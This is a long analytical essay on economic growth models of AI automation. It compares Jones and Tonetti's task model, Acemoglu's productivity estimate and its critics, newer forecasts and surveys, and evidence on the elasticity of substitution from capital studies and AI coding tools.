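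The simulation includes automation in the feedback loop between output and ideas. New ideas make machines much more productive and people only slightly more productive, so firms automate more tasks as wages rise.

Tasks lie along a curve from most to least suited to machines. Jones and Tonetti choose its shape to match the automated share and capital's share of income between 1950 and 2023. They have no data for the end of the curve, so they try a version for each of the three long-run cases. In these versions, machines are never able to do 3 percent of the tasks, can do all of them by some date, or, in the baseline, approach full automation without reaching it.

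They also try two speeds of machine improvement. In one, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points faster than people, as they have in private business. In the other, machines across the whole economy improve 9.5 points faster than people, as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
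| Later growth | About 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 3% higher in 2040, 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040, 7.4 times in 2050 |
| Long-run outcome in the baseline | Growth rises towards 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

If past patterns continue, the three versions of the curve give almost the same path for 75 years, even though growth eventually explodes in one and falls back to about 0.5 percent in another. If improvement is instead like that of computers, the paths separate much sooner, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

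The two slow-growth figures are slightly inconsistent. For income to be 13 percent above trend in 2060, growth has to exceed trend by an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year for 40 years. If growth rose steadily from 2.0 percent in 2020 to 2.5 percent in 2075, it would exceed trend by an average of less than 0.2 points a year up to 2060. The simulated economy probably reaches 2.5 percent closer to 2060, which is still a slow acceleration.

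Some of the slow acceleration also has little to do with AI. The accounting implies that Z has been falling by 0.6 percent a year, and in the simulation this decline gradually fades to zero. That would eventually add 0.6 percentage points to growth, more than the entire rise from 2.0 to 2.5 percent. But because the decline fades slowly, its fading probably explains only part of the rise by 2075.

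The fast simulation starts in 2020 with income already growing 4.2 percent a year, a pace the American economy has not sustained since then. It therefore makes more sense to count from the year in which machines throughout the economy begin to improve like computers than to rely on the simulation's calendar dates. Growth passes 6 percent within 10 years of that point and gets close to 10 percent after 20.

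### Why growth near the threshold changes slowly

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback by Φ. Suppose that 1 percent more ideas makes machines θ_m percent better at their tasks and people θ_h percent better at theirs. If capital's share of income is steady at s, then

Φ = r × (θ_h + s/(1−s) × θ_m)

The bracket is the percentage by which income per person rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, including the effect of the extra machines that the higher income pays for. Multiplying it by r gives the effect of spending 1 percent more output on research. Φ measures how much of an initial 1 percent increase feeds back, as the strength of the loops does in the model by Davidson and colleagues.

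In both simulations r is 1/3, θ_h is 0.5 and s/(1−s) is about 0.57. The difference is in θ_m.

- With past patterns, θ_m is 4.13, so Φ = (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13)/3 = 0.95.
- With computer-like improvement, θ_m is 9.96, so Φ = (0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96)/3 = 2.06.

Income per person is only part of total output, which also grows with the population. If the population grows at the rate n, then in the long run g_y = Φ × (g_y + n), and so

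g_y = Φ n/(1−Φ)

At Φ = 0.95 and n = 1 percent, long-run growth is (0.95/0.05) × 1 percent, or 19 percent a year, nearly ten times today's rate. At Φ = 0.9 it would be 9 percent, and at Φ = 1 or above growth explodes instead of settling at a steady rate.

An economy heading for 19 percent growth can stay near 2 percent for decades because the feedback between output and ideas starts out almost balanced. In 2020, total output and research spending both grow 3 percent a year (2 percent from income per person and 1 percent from population). With r at one third, that is just enough to keep ideas growing at their initial rate of 1 percent a year, so ideas grow faster only after automation has pushed output growth above 3 percent. At Φ = 0.95, each extra 1 percent of output leads to a further 0.95 percent, then 0.90 percent, and so on, eventually adding up to 20 percent. Reaching half of that total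 takes about 13 rounds, and each round takes time because the economy has to do the research and build the machines.

Even with a Φ of 2.06, income takes decades to become infinite. Jones and Tonetti get 23 years from the simple equation for hyperbolic growth, using Φ as the exponent and a starting rate of 4.2 percent, and about 40 years from the full simulation. They call the simple equation a rough approximation because it tracks one quantity, while the simulation tracks two.

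### How well the data determine Φ

Jones and Tonetti also show how Φ relates to quantities that economists can try to measure:

Φ ≈ (g_h + q/(1−σ)) / g_Y

where g_Y is the initial growth rate of total output. With g_h = 0.5, q = 1.7, σ = 0.3 and g_Y = 3, all but σ in percent, this gives about 1. The figure for g_h is their own guess at how fast people get better at a given task without better machines. They ask how much better a graduate today would be than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer, and conclude that there is probably little difference.

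Small changes in the inputs lead to very different predictions. If q is half as large, Φ is about 0.57 and growth eventually falls to 1.3 percent a year. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ is 1.3 and growth explodes. So the data since 1950 cannot show whether continued automation at the historical rate leads to explosive growth or to slower growth than today's.

In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and found Φ = 1.40, which by the short formula gives infinite income after about 178 years. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3, and the baseline no longer produced an explosion. Yet the forecast for 2060 only fell from 19 percent above trend to 13 percent, and Jones gave 15 percent in a talk on 1 May. The forecast of slow acceleration through 2060 therefore holds up fairly well, as long as the automation rate is about right.

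The fast simulation's results are less stable. In the May talk, growth reached 13 percent in 2040 instead of nearly 10 percent, and income in 2050 was 23.5 times the old trend instead of 7.4 times. When growth is close to exploding, a slightly faster start makes income much higher a few decades later.

Jones and Tonetti seem to have lowered σ again since then. Bayesian Investor's July critique, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), gives their value as 0.2. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two results from their working paper that fit this value. If tasks worth 1 percent of GDP become ten times as productive, output rises by less than 1 percent, but if the same tasks become a tenth as productive, output immediately falls by 68 percent. The task formula gives that 68 percent fall at σ = 0.2, compared with 39 percent at σ = 0.3.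 With q unchanged, a σ of 0.2 would lower Φ to about 0.88 and long-run growth to 7 percent.

### If AI automates faster than computers did

Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and expect reality to fall between them. The simulation that continues past patterns is a reasonable guide to slow automation, though a lower q would mean less growth. The computer simulation is a weaker guide to the upper end, because it includes only one source of that industry's growth. TFP in computer making grew 12.8 percent a year. About 4 points of this came from the lead of machines over people (0.41 × 9.5), and up to 9 points came from general improvements. The simulation leaves out the general improvements, so the "whole economy like computers" starts out growing at only 4.2 percent.

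The computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent was not a natural maximum. Income per person grows at 0.5 + q/0.7 percent a year if q stays constant, σ is 0.3, and investment supplies enough machines to keep capital's share steady.

| Remaining human tasks taken over each year | Growth of income per person | Years for machines to go from 81% to 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.9% | 78 |
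| 4% | 6.2% | 33 |
| 10% | 15% | 13 |
| 20% | 29% | 7 |

Even with strong weak links, growth would be roughly explosive if machines took over a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, which is 12 times the historical rate. The economy would also have to build the machines. If 20 percent of output goes into investment and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, capital can grow 30 percent a year only if each unit produces more than four times as much output as it does now.

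Bayesian Investor expects such a break, predicting robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. On this view, AI systems crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when what they learned in one task began to help with others. Jones and Tonetti's data would hardly show this change, because their series end between 2017 and 2023.

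The criticism of the data is sound, and it also applies to the curve of task difficulty, which historical data constrain only for the 81 percent of tasks that machines already do. For the rest, Jones and Tonetti assume a long tail of ever harder tasks. That assumption fits single-purpose machines well, since each new task needs a new invention. If a single general system could learn most of the remaining tasks, many would be automated at about the same time, and the historical rate of automation would not predict the change.

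But the prediction for 2030 has weaker evidence behind it than the criticism does. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on benchmarks of cognitive work and claims that physical work will see the same progress. Many tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for several decades are at least partly physical, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient at night.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement over this paper largely to weak links. Bayesian Investor agrees that weak links explain most of the model's slow growth, but argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. The arithmetic supports paying more attention to q. At the historical automation rate, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases growth only from 2.6 to 3.9 percent. At σ = 0.3, raising q from 1.7 to 20 percent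 increases it from 2.9 to 29 percent.

In his essay on AI and the economic future, Charles Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all weak links. According to a disclosure in the Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the essay.

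## Why some economists expect small gains within ten years

The growth models differ mainly in what they predict once machines have taken over a large part of the work. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, instead estimates how much work AI will take over in the next ten years. He finds so little that the long-run dispute hardly affects his answer. He estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Other economists have put different inputs into the same formula and got ten times as much.

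### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If the cost of an activity falls by 5 percent and the activity makes up 10 percent of the economy, the whole economy can produce about 0.5 percent more from the same inputs. For AI, the gain in TFP is therefore the share of the economy that AI affects, times the average cost saving there. Acemoglu splits these two quantities into four numbers:

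- AI could speed up 19.9 percent of tasks, measured by their share of GDP. This figure comes from a 2023 study of language models by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.
- Firms would find AI profitable for 23 percent of those tasks, a figure from a 2024 study of computer vision.
- AI saves 27 percent of labour costs where firms use it, the average result of two experiments with writers and customer service staff.
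- Labour accounts for 57 percent of the cost of the exposed tasks.

Multiplying them gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

or 0.7 percent over the whole decade, which is 0.07 points a year. The April 2024 draft, which the blog Marginal Revolution quotes in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), has 0.71 percent. It then lowers the figure to less than 0.55 percent, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from.

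The theorem holds for small changes at any elasticity of substitution, σ. In Acemoglu's estimate, AI affects labour costs worth 2.6 percent of GDP (0.199 × 0.23 × 0.57) and cuts them by 27 percent. The exact task formula gives an output gain of 0.8 percent at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 percent at σ = 2. Even if AI did this work at no cost, output would rise by only 5.4 percent at σ = 0.5. An economist who expects explosive growth eventually could therefore accept Acemoglu's result for the next ten years, provided his four inputs (the three numbers multiplied above and the 27 percent saving) are right.

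### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep the formula and change three of the inputs. (Philippe Aghion is also one of the economists behind the task model with weak links.)

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of these where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
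| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 9.7 |

The share of tasks exposed to AI makes the largest difference. Eloundou and colleagues judged tasks one by one, while the study behind the 60 percent looked at the abilities that jobs require. For profitability, Aghion and Bunel start from the same computer vision study as Acemoglu but let computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the profitable share from 23 to about 50 percent within a decade. Their larger cost saving comes partly from a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu left it out because it tested too narrow a task. They also use a gain of 25 percent for customer service, its level after a few months, instead of 14 percent, its level in the first month.

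Acemoglu's profitability figure seems the hardest of his inputs to defend, since it implies that the cost of using AI won't fall for ten years. Changing that figure alone to 50 percent would raise his result to about 0.15 points a year. But the 60 percent is doubtful too, because its broader definition of what AI can affect includes tasks where AI helps less. Aghion and Bunel still multiply it by savings measured in writing, customer chat and programming, where AI was already useful. Their result ranges from 0.07 points a year with the lowest value they found for each input to 1.24 with the highest.

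They also compare AI with earlier technologies. During the electricity wave of the 1920s, labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year. During the computer wave that began in the mid-1990s, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent in the United States. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points to annual productivity growth. Both waves ended, and growth fell to 1.4 and 1.0 percent respectively. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains from using AI in production to end too, once every firm that can use it does so. AI would then have raised the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Even a gain of 0.68 points a year for ten years would leave the economy only about 7 percent more productive.

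### What both estimates leave out

Neither calculation includes machines that produce ideas. Aghion and Bunel say theirs may therefore be a lower bound, though they warn that a few dominant technology firms could hold growth back by keeping out competitors. They cite GNoME, an AI system that suggests new materials, as an example of both the promise and the difficulty of using machines to produce ideas, because someone still has to make and test the materials. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ways AI could affect it.

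The formula also omits new products, because it covers only savings on work that people already do. Acemoglu himself considers new products the more promising source of large gains. In a June 2026 interview with Fortune (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*), he says that AI would help workers most by letting them offer things they could not offer before, much as podcasts expanded the demand for news.

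The inputs also reflect the AI of 2023 and early 2024. The estimates of cost savings come from experiments in which people did the work with a chatbot's help. Many users now give the AI the whole task, which can save far more labour. The formula also keeps the saving on each task fixed, so a saving measured in the first months of use leaves out later improvements in the machines. Jones and Tonetti find that these improvements are the main source of gains from automation.

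### Newer estimates by the same method

In the Fortune interview, Acemoglu still expects AI to raise total factor productivity by only about 0.55 percent over ten years. He expects it to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks in that time, and GDP to rise by 1 to 1.5 percent. He says much larger gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near. His low estimate therefore depends largely on what he expects AI to be able to do.

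Most newer estimates are higher. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) apply Acemoglu's framework to 65 American industries. They find that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, compared with the 0.6 at the top of their 2024 range. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services, which is why the gains differ between countries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a SUERF summary of related work by the same team, gives 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth for the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan. The AI company Anthropic estimates 0.7 to 1.8 points using data on how people use its system Claude, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026).

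*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, is the newest version of the calculation. It multiplies labour's 60 percent share of income by the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of that work actually done with AI, and the saving each time AI is used. The paper assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios for 2030. The TFP column in this table comes from the simple multiplication, with savings in logarithms.

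| | Tasks affected | Share of that work done with AI | Cost saving | TFP gain | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 26–36% | 0.3–0.4% | Not reported |
| Modest, 2030 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial, 2030 | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.2% | 8.3% |
| Extreme, 2030 | 50% | 60% | 55% | 14% | 32% |

The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain by 2030. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 percent a year by then, halfway to explosive growth, even though σ is 0.5 and AI affects no physical tasks. In all three scenarios, firms build machines to do the automated work, and the workers this frees move to other tasks. GDP therefore rises more than twice as much as TFP, so a small TFP gain can come with a larger gain in output.

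The starting values for 2026 are rough. The 14 percent comes from observed use of Claude, and Korinek and colleagues chose 10 percent after looking at surveys of how many firms use AI. Together they imply that AI already does about 1.4 percent of the economy's human work (0.14 × 0.10), almost a third of the 4.6 percent that Acemoglu's inputs allow for a whole decade. I would not rely on the exact fraction, but it makes his forecast look low unless adoption slows soon.

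Korinek and colleagues also include the production of ideas, and find that it adds very little by 2030. In their model, AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so research spending rises only as much as GDP does. In the extreme scenario, it ends up about a third higher than it would without AI. With returns to research of 0.35, this increase would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because faster research takes decades to add up.

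This supports Acemoglu's decision to ignore new ideas in a short forecast, but only for technology in general. The model takes the pace of AI progress as given, so it can reflect AI research that speeds up AI only through higher values for the three inputs. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for new ideas is probably a lower bound.

### What economists and forecasters expect

The long-run survey that Davidson relied on did not mention AI. A newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and several academic economists, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), included questions about growth under rapid AI progress. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to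 February 2026 and took eight hours to complete on average.

Respondents forecast the average annual growth of US GDP in 2025–2029 and in 2045–2049. They first gave forecasts that included all their uncertainty about AI, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can compress years of research into months or days, and can power robots that help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do, but the scenario doesn't specify how widely it is used. The table gives each group's median.

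| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and superforecasters 12.6 percent. Even if it happens, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, slower than the 4.1 percent that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. TFP would grow 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.5. The economists are uncertain about these numbers. When Karger and colleagues pool their forecasts for the rapid scenario, the 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s is 8.4 percent, still far below explosive growth of 30 percent.

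These answers imply that very capable machines would make the American economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 32 percent above its path without AI as early as 2030, with much less capable machines. The surveyed economists attributed their caution mainly to slow adoption, citing the precedents of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

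Disagreement about long-run growth came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from views of how fast AI will progress. Tom Cunningham, an economist who compared published forecasts in 2025, had argued the opposite. In terms of Acemoglu's formula, people who agree about which tasks AI could do still disagree about how much firms will use it and how much it will cut costs.

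The sample is small and selective. About 3 percent of invited experts completed the survey, and only two of the economists came from the group of well-known ones, such as Nobel laureates. The superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, so their record is weak evidence that they can predict growth twenty years ahead.

A better sample would still measure only what people believe. One economist may answer 3.5 percent because weak links limit output, and another because governments would restrict AI, so the median doesn't support either explanation. Many respondents also reasoned from the slow spread of electricity and computers. Charles Jones uses the same evidence to argue that gains will take time, so their similar numbers don't independently support his model.

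A second survey shows how much forecasts depend on whether people are asked about growth itself or its inputs. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults about inputs such as which tasks AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. Using the median answers, the model predicts that GDP in 2030 will be about 8 percent above its path without AI, or roughly two extra points of growth a year until then. Members of the public whom Karger and colleagues had asked for a growth rate some months earlier expected 2.4 percent a year, almost exactly the current rate.

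## Whether abundant machine work can make up for scarce human work

The elasticity of substitution, σ, barely affects forecasts for the next ten years as long as AI affects only a small part of the economy, but it matters a great deal over longer periods. Suppose machines and people each do half of all tasks, and machine labour rises tenfold. At σ = 1, effective labour (the combined result of all the tasks) rises 3.2 times. At σ = 0.3, it rises 1.34 times, and even unlimited machine labour could raise it only 1.35 times.

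Davidson and colleagues assume the first value when they calculate their 13 percent threshold, and Jones and Tonetti use the second in their simulations. Nobody has measured σ for AI and people across a whole economy, so the choice between the two values rests on indirect evidence.

The parameter σ describes whether more of one task makes up for less of another, for example whether a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses could manage with fewer nurses. A low σ doesn't mean that AI is a poor replacement for a person, because in the task models machines can replace people completely at any task they can do.

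### What studies of capital and labour show

Jones and Tonetti base their value on studies of how firms combine capital and labour. In the work they cite, Gechert and colleagues (2022) use a meta-analysis to argue for an average elasticity of 0.3, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025) estimates about 0.4 to 0.5.

These studies measure how much more capital firms use per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. Part of that response comes from firms handing more tasks to machines. The task model's σ excludes this part because it is defined with the division of tasks between people and machines held fixed. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the published estimates as upper bounds on σ.

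The argument supports a σ below 1 better than it supports a σ of 0.3. If the true upper bound is 0.7, σ could be 0.3 or 0.6. In the example above, a σ of 0.6 would raise the ceiling on effective labour from 1.35 to 2.8 times its starting level.

The estimates may also not carry over to AI. They come from periods when the cost of capital relative to wages changed gradually, and an elasticity that holds for small changes may not hold if machine labour becomes thousands of times more plentiful, as advocates of explosive growth expect. In addition, most of the capital in the data consists of things like buildings, vehicles and factory equipment, which people work in or operate. A low elasticity is unsurprising for this kind of capital, since a truck can't deliver anything without a driver. An AI system that drives the truck is also capital, but it replaces the driver.

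This could bias the estimates in either direction. Cheap cognitive work might substitute for other tasks more easily than trucks do, as when online banking replaces visits to a branch. But it might substitute less easily if the tasks left for people are mostly physical care or decisions that someone has to take responsibility for.

### What the fall in computers' share of income shows

Jones and Tonetti add a second piece of evidence, the share of American business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, while computing power grew enormously. A σ below 1 predicts this decline, as with farming in Baumol's account.

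However, the decline is much too small for a σ of 0.3 to explain by itself. When the relative price of an input falls to a fraction p of its old level and the set of tasks stays the same, spending on it relative to everything else changes by the factor

p^(1−σ)

Suppose computing has become 100 times cheaper relative to other inputs since 2000. At σ = 0.3, computers' share would have been multiplied by 0.01^0.7, or 0.04, falling from 4.3 to about 0.2 percent. For cheaper computing alone to explain the actual fall to 3.0 percent, σ would have to be about 0.92.

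Jones and Tonetti would presumably answer that computers took over many new tasks after 2000, which raised their share of income while falling prices lowered it. That is plausible, and it strengthens the case for σ below 1, since the share fell even though computers were doing more. But the size of the decline then depends on both σ and the number of new tasks, neither of which is known. The income share is therefore good evidence that σ is below 1, but hardly any evidence about whether it is nearer to 0.3 or 0.9, values at which the growth models make very different predictions.

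### How much extra code becomes finished software

Software development offers more direct evidence, because developers use AI heavily and their work leaves records at every stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and collaborating on code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

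The study covers three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a whole task and return a proposed change. The study estimates how much each tool raises a developer's output at six stages, from lines of code to finished releases. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a pull request asks other developers to review changes and merge them into the project. The table shows the effects measured in weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

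| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, fitted model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | Starting point | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

When Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of all three generations, commits rise by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. These totals slightly exaggerate the gap because they include commits by autonomous agents. The agents cannot publish a release themselves, so the study reports no effect on releases for them. Without the agents, commits rise by about 140 percent and releases by the same 30 percent.

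To estimate σ, the study treats each stage as a combination of what comes from the stage before and the human effort needed to turn it into something larger. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by the factor

[θ A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−θ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the previous stage's output rises by 1 percent. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best fit the autocomplete results and produce the fitted column in the table. At those values, unlimited output at one stage can raise the next stage's output by at most 59 percent. Unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5 percent, slightly less than the 10 percent measured for autocomplete. Interactive agents reach 20 percent because, in the model, they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests.

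This is the closest anyone has come to measuring σ between AI and human effort, and the result is close to the value Jones and Tonetti chose for entirely different reasons. Demirer and colleagues call it suggestive, which seems right, since they assume that σ and θ are the same at every stage and that developers do not shift their time to the stages that slow them down. The fit also depends heavily on the first step, from lines to files, which accounts for about 70 percent of the logarithmic decline from lines to releases. A developer who writes three times as much code may put more of it in each file, in which case that drop has little to do with scarce human effort.

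Releases are an imperfect measure of final output too, since a team can put more features into each release instead of publishing more often. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Either the extra apps are not very good, or people take time to find them. In the second case, the scarce input is users' attention, which coding tools do not supply.

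### What happens when a firm removes the bottleneck

Human review limits software output only as long as firms require it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a twelve-month goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged.

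The average active developer at the company made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The study's main estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46, after removing changes that affected all developers in the same month. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14 to 18 percent, with weak statistical support, although these methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use. The developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

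Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, so the number with such comments rose only about 1.7-fold, not much faster than the number of reviewers. If the company had required a written human review for every change, its output could not have grown nearly as much. AI tools came to review 84 percent of pull requests, up from 19 percent, and a third of all changes went through without any human review.

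The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. Perhaps much of the human review was never essential, or perhaps it was and the harm has not appeared yet.

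This case gives evidence for both sides of the dispute about σ. Careful human review was a weak link, as the theory of slow growth predicts, but it stopped limiting output within about a year because the company gave most of the reviewing to machines. The study also found a gain of 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, too small to distinguish from zero. Newer repositories use more modern technology, so the difference may not be due to age itself. But if AI works better on recently built systems, the gains should grow as firms replace their old ones.

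### Why substitution may become easier over time

Firms can reorganise around a plentiful input, given time, and their customers can switch products. A school might not be able to replace its teachers with software, but some of its pupils can leave for a course that uses no teachers at all. The elasticity for the economy as a whole then combines what happens inside firms with what buyers do:

economy-wide elasticity = (1−χ) σ + χ ε

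Here σ is the elasticity within each firm, and ε measures how readily buyers switch between products when their prices change. The weight χ depends on how much products differ in their use of machines. It is 0 if all products need the same mix of machine and human work, and 1 if every product is made entirely by machines or entirely by people.

With σ = 0.3 and ε = 2, the economy-wide elasticity is 0.47 at χ = 0.1 and 1.15 at χ = 0.5. So if AI makes many products without any human work, the economy could behave as though σ were above 1, even if no firm gets better at replacing one task with another. But ε is high only between products that serve the same purpose. People will swap one maths course for another, but they won't accept cheap software in place of a nurse. Across broad categories, spending has moved toward the sectors with slow productivity growth, as Baumol described, which implies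 a low ε between them.

Reorganisation inside firms is also easy to count twice. When a firm redesigns its work so that machines can do something people used to do, in the task model this is a rise in the automated share, f. An economist who looks only at how much capital and labour the firm uses will record the same change as a high elasticity of substitution. Both descriptions are legitimate, but a forecast that combines a high long-run elasticity with rapid automation counts the change twice.

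In the baseline simulation by Jones and Tonetti, capital's share of income stays at roughly 36 percent for centuries while machines become vastly more productive, even though σ is 0.3. An elasticity of 1 would also produce a constant share. Here the share holds steady because new automation raises it while cheaper machine work lowers it, the two opposing effects that Jones and Liu described. In the long run, an economy full of weak links can therefore look much like the one that Davidson and colleagues assume, provided that firms always find another task to automate.

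### How fast automation would have to be

Davidson and colleagues found that growth can still explode with σ below 1 if the ratio of human to automated tasks falls at least (1−σ) times as fast as the ratio of AI labour to human labour grows.

The condition follows from the formula for income shares behind that tug of war, here with M for machine labour and N for human labour:

machines' share / people's share = (f/(1−f))^(1/σ) × (M/N)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

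Machines' share matters because it is also the percentage by which effective labour rises when machine labour rises by 1 percent. At σ = 1 it equals f and doesn't depend on how plentiful machines are. Below 1, the second factor shrinks as machine labour grows, so the feedback loops weaken. To keep them from weakening, the first factor has to grow at least as fast as the second one shrinks. Multiplying both growth rates by σ gives

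growth of f/(1−f) ≥ (1−σ) × growth of M/N

If AI labour doubles each year relative to human labour and σ is 0.3, the ratio of human to automated tasks must fall by about 38 percent a year (2^(−0.7) ≈ 0.62). The table shows the implications for an economy in which machines start out doing half of the tasks.

| σ | Yearly fall needed in the ratio | Automated share after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
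| 0.2 | 43% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 92% | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 85% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 74% | 89% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 59% | 67% |
| 1 | None | 50% | 50% |

Output depends heavily on whether automation keeps up with the table. At σ = 0.3, with equal amounts of machine and human labour at the start, effective labour rises 13-fold in five years if it does. If automation stops at half of the tasks, effective labour rises by 35 percent and then stops growing. Machine labour grows 32-fold in both cases.

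In an explosion, machine labour doesn't just double every year but grows faster and faster, so automation must speed up too. If machine labour grew 400-fold in a year, as it eventually does in the simulations by Davidson and colleagues, the ratio of human to automated tasks would have to fall by more than 98 percent in that year. As machine labour approaches infinity, the ratio must approach zero. The condition therefore amounts to full automation at a pace set by the growth of machine labour. This agrees with the earlier result by Aghion and colleagues that a singularity with σ below 1 requires machines to do every task.

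Satisfying the condition is not enough for explosive growth, because the feedback loops must also be strong enough. Jones and Tonetti's baseline model, in which capital's share stays constant, just about satisfies the condition. Growth in the model still eventually settles at a steady rate, because its feedback loops are slightly too weak for an explosion.

In both families of models, full automation can bring explosive growth, but at σ below 1, automation that stops partway cannot sustain it. The families differ in how soon machines learn the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so the ratio of human to automated tasks fell by about 3 percent a year. At σ = 0.3, that pace could keep up with machine labour growing about 4 percent a year faster than human labour. To keep up with a yearly doubling of machine labour,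 automation would have to be about 16 times as fast.

### Reasons to expect a faster pace

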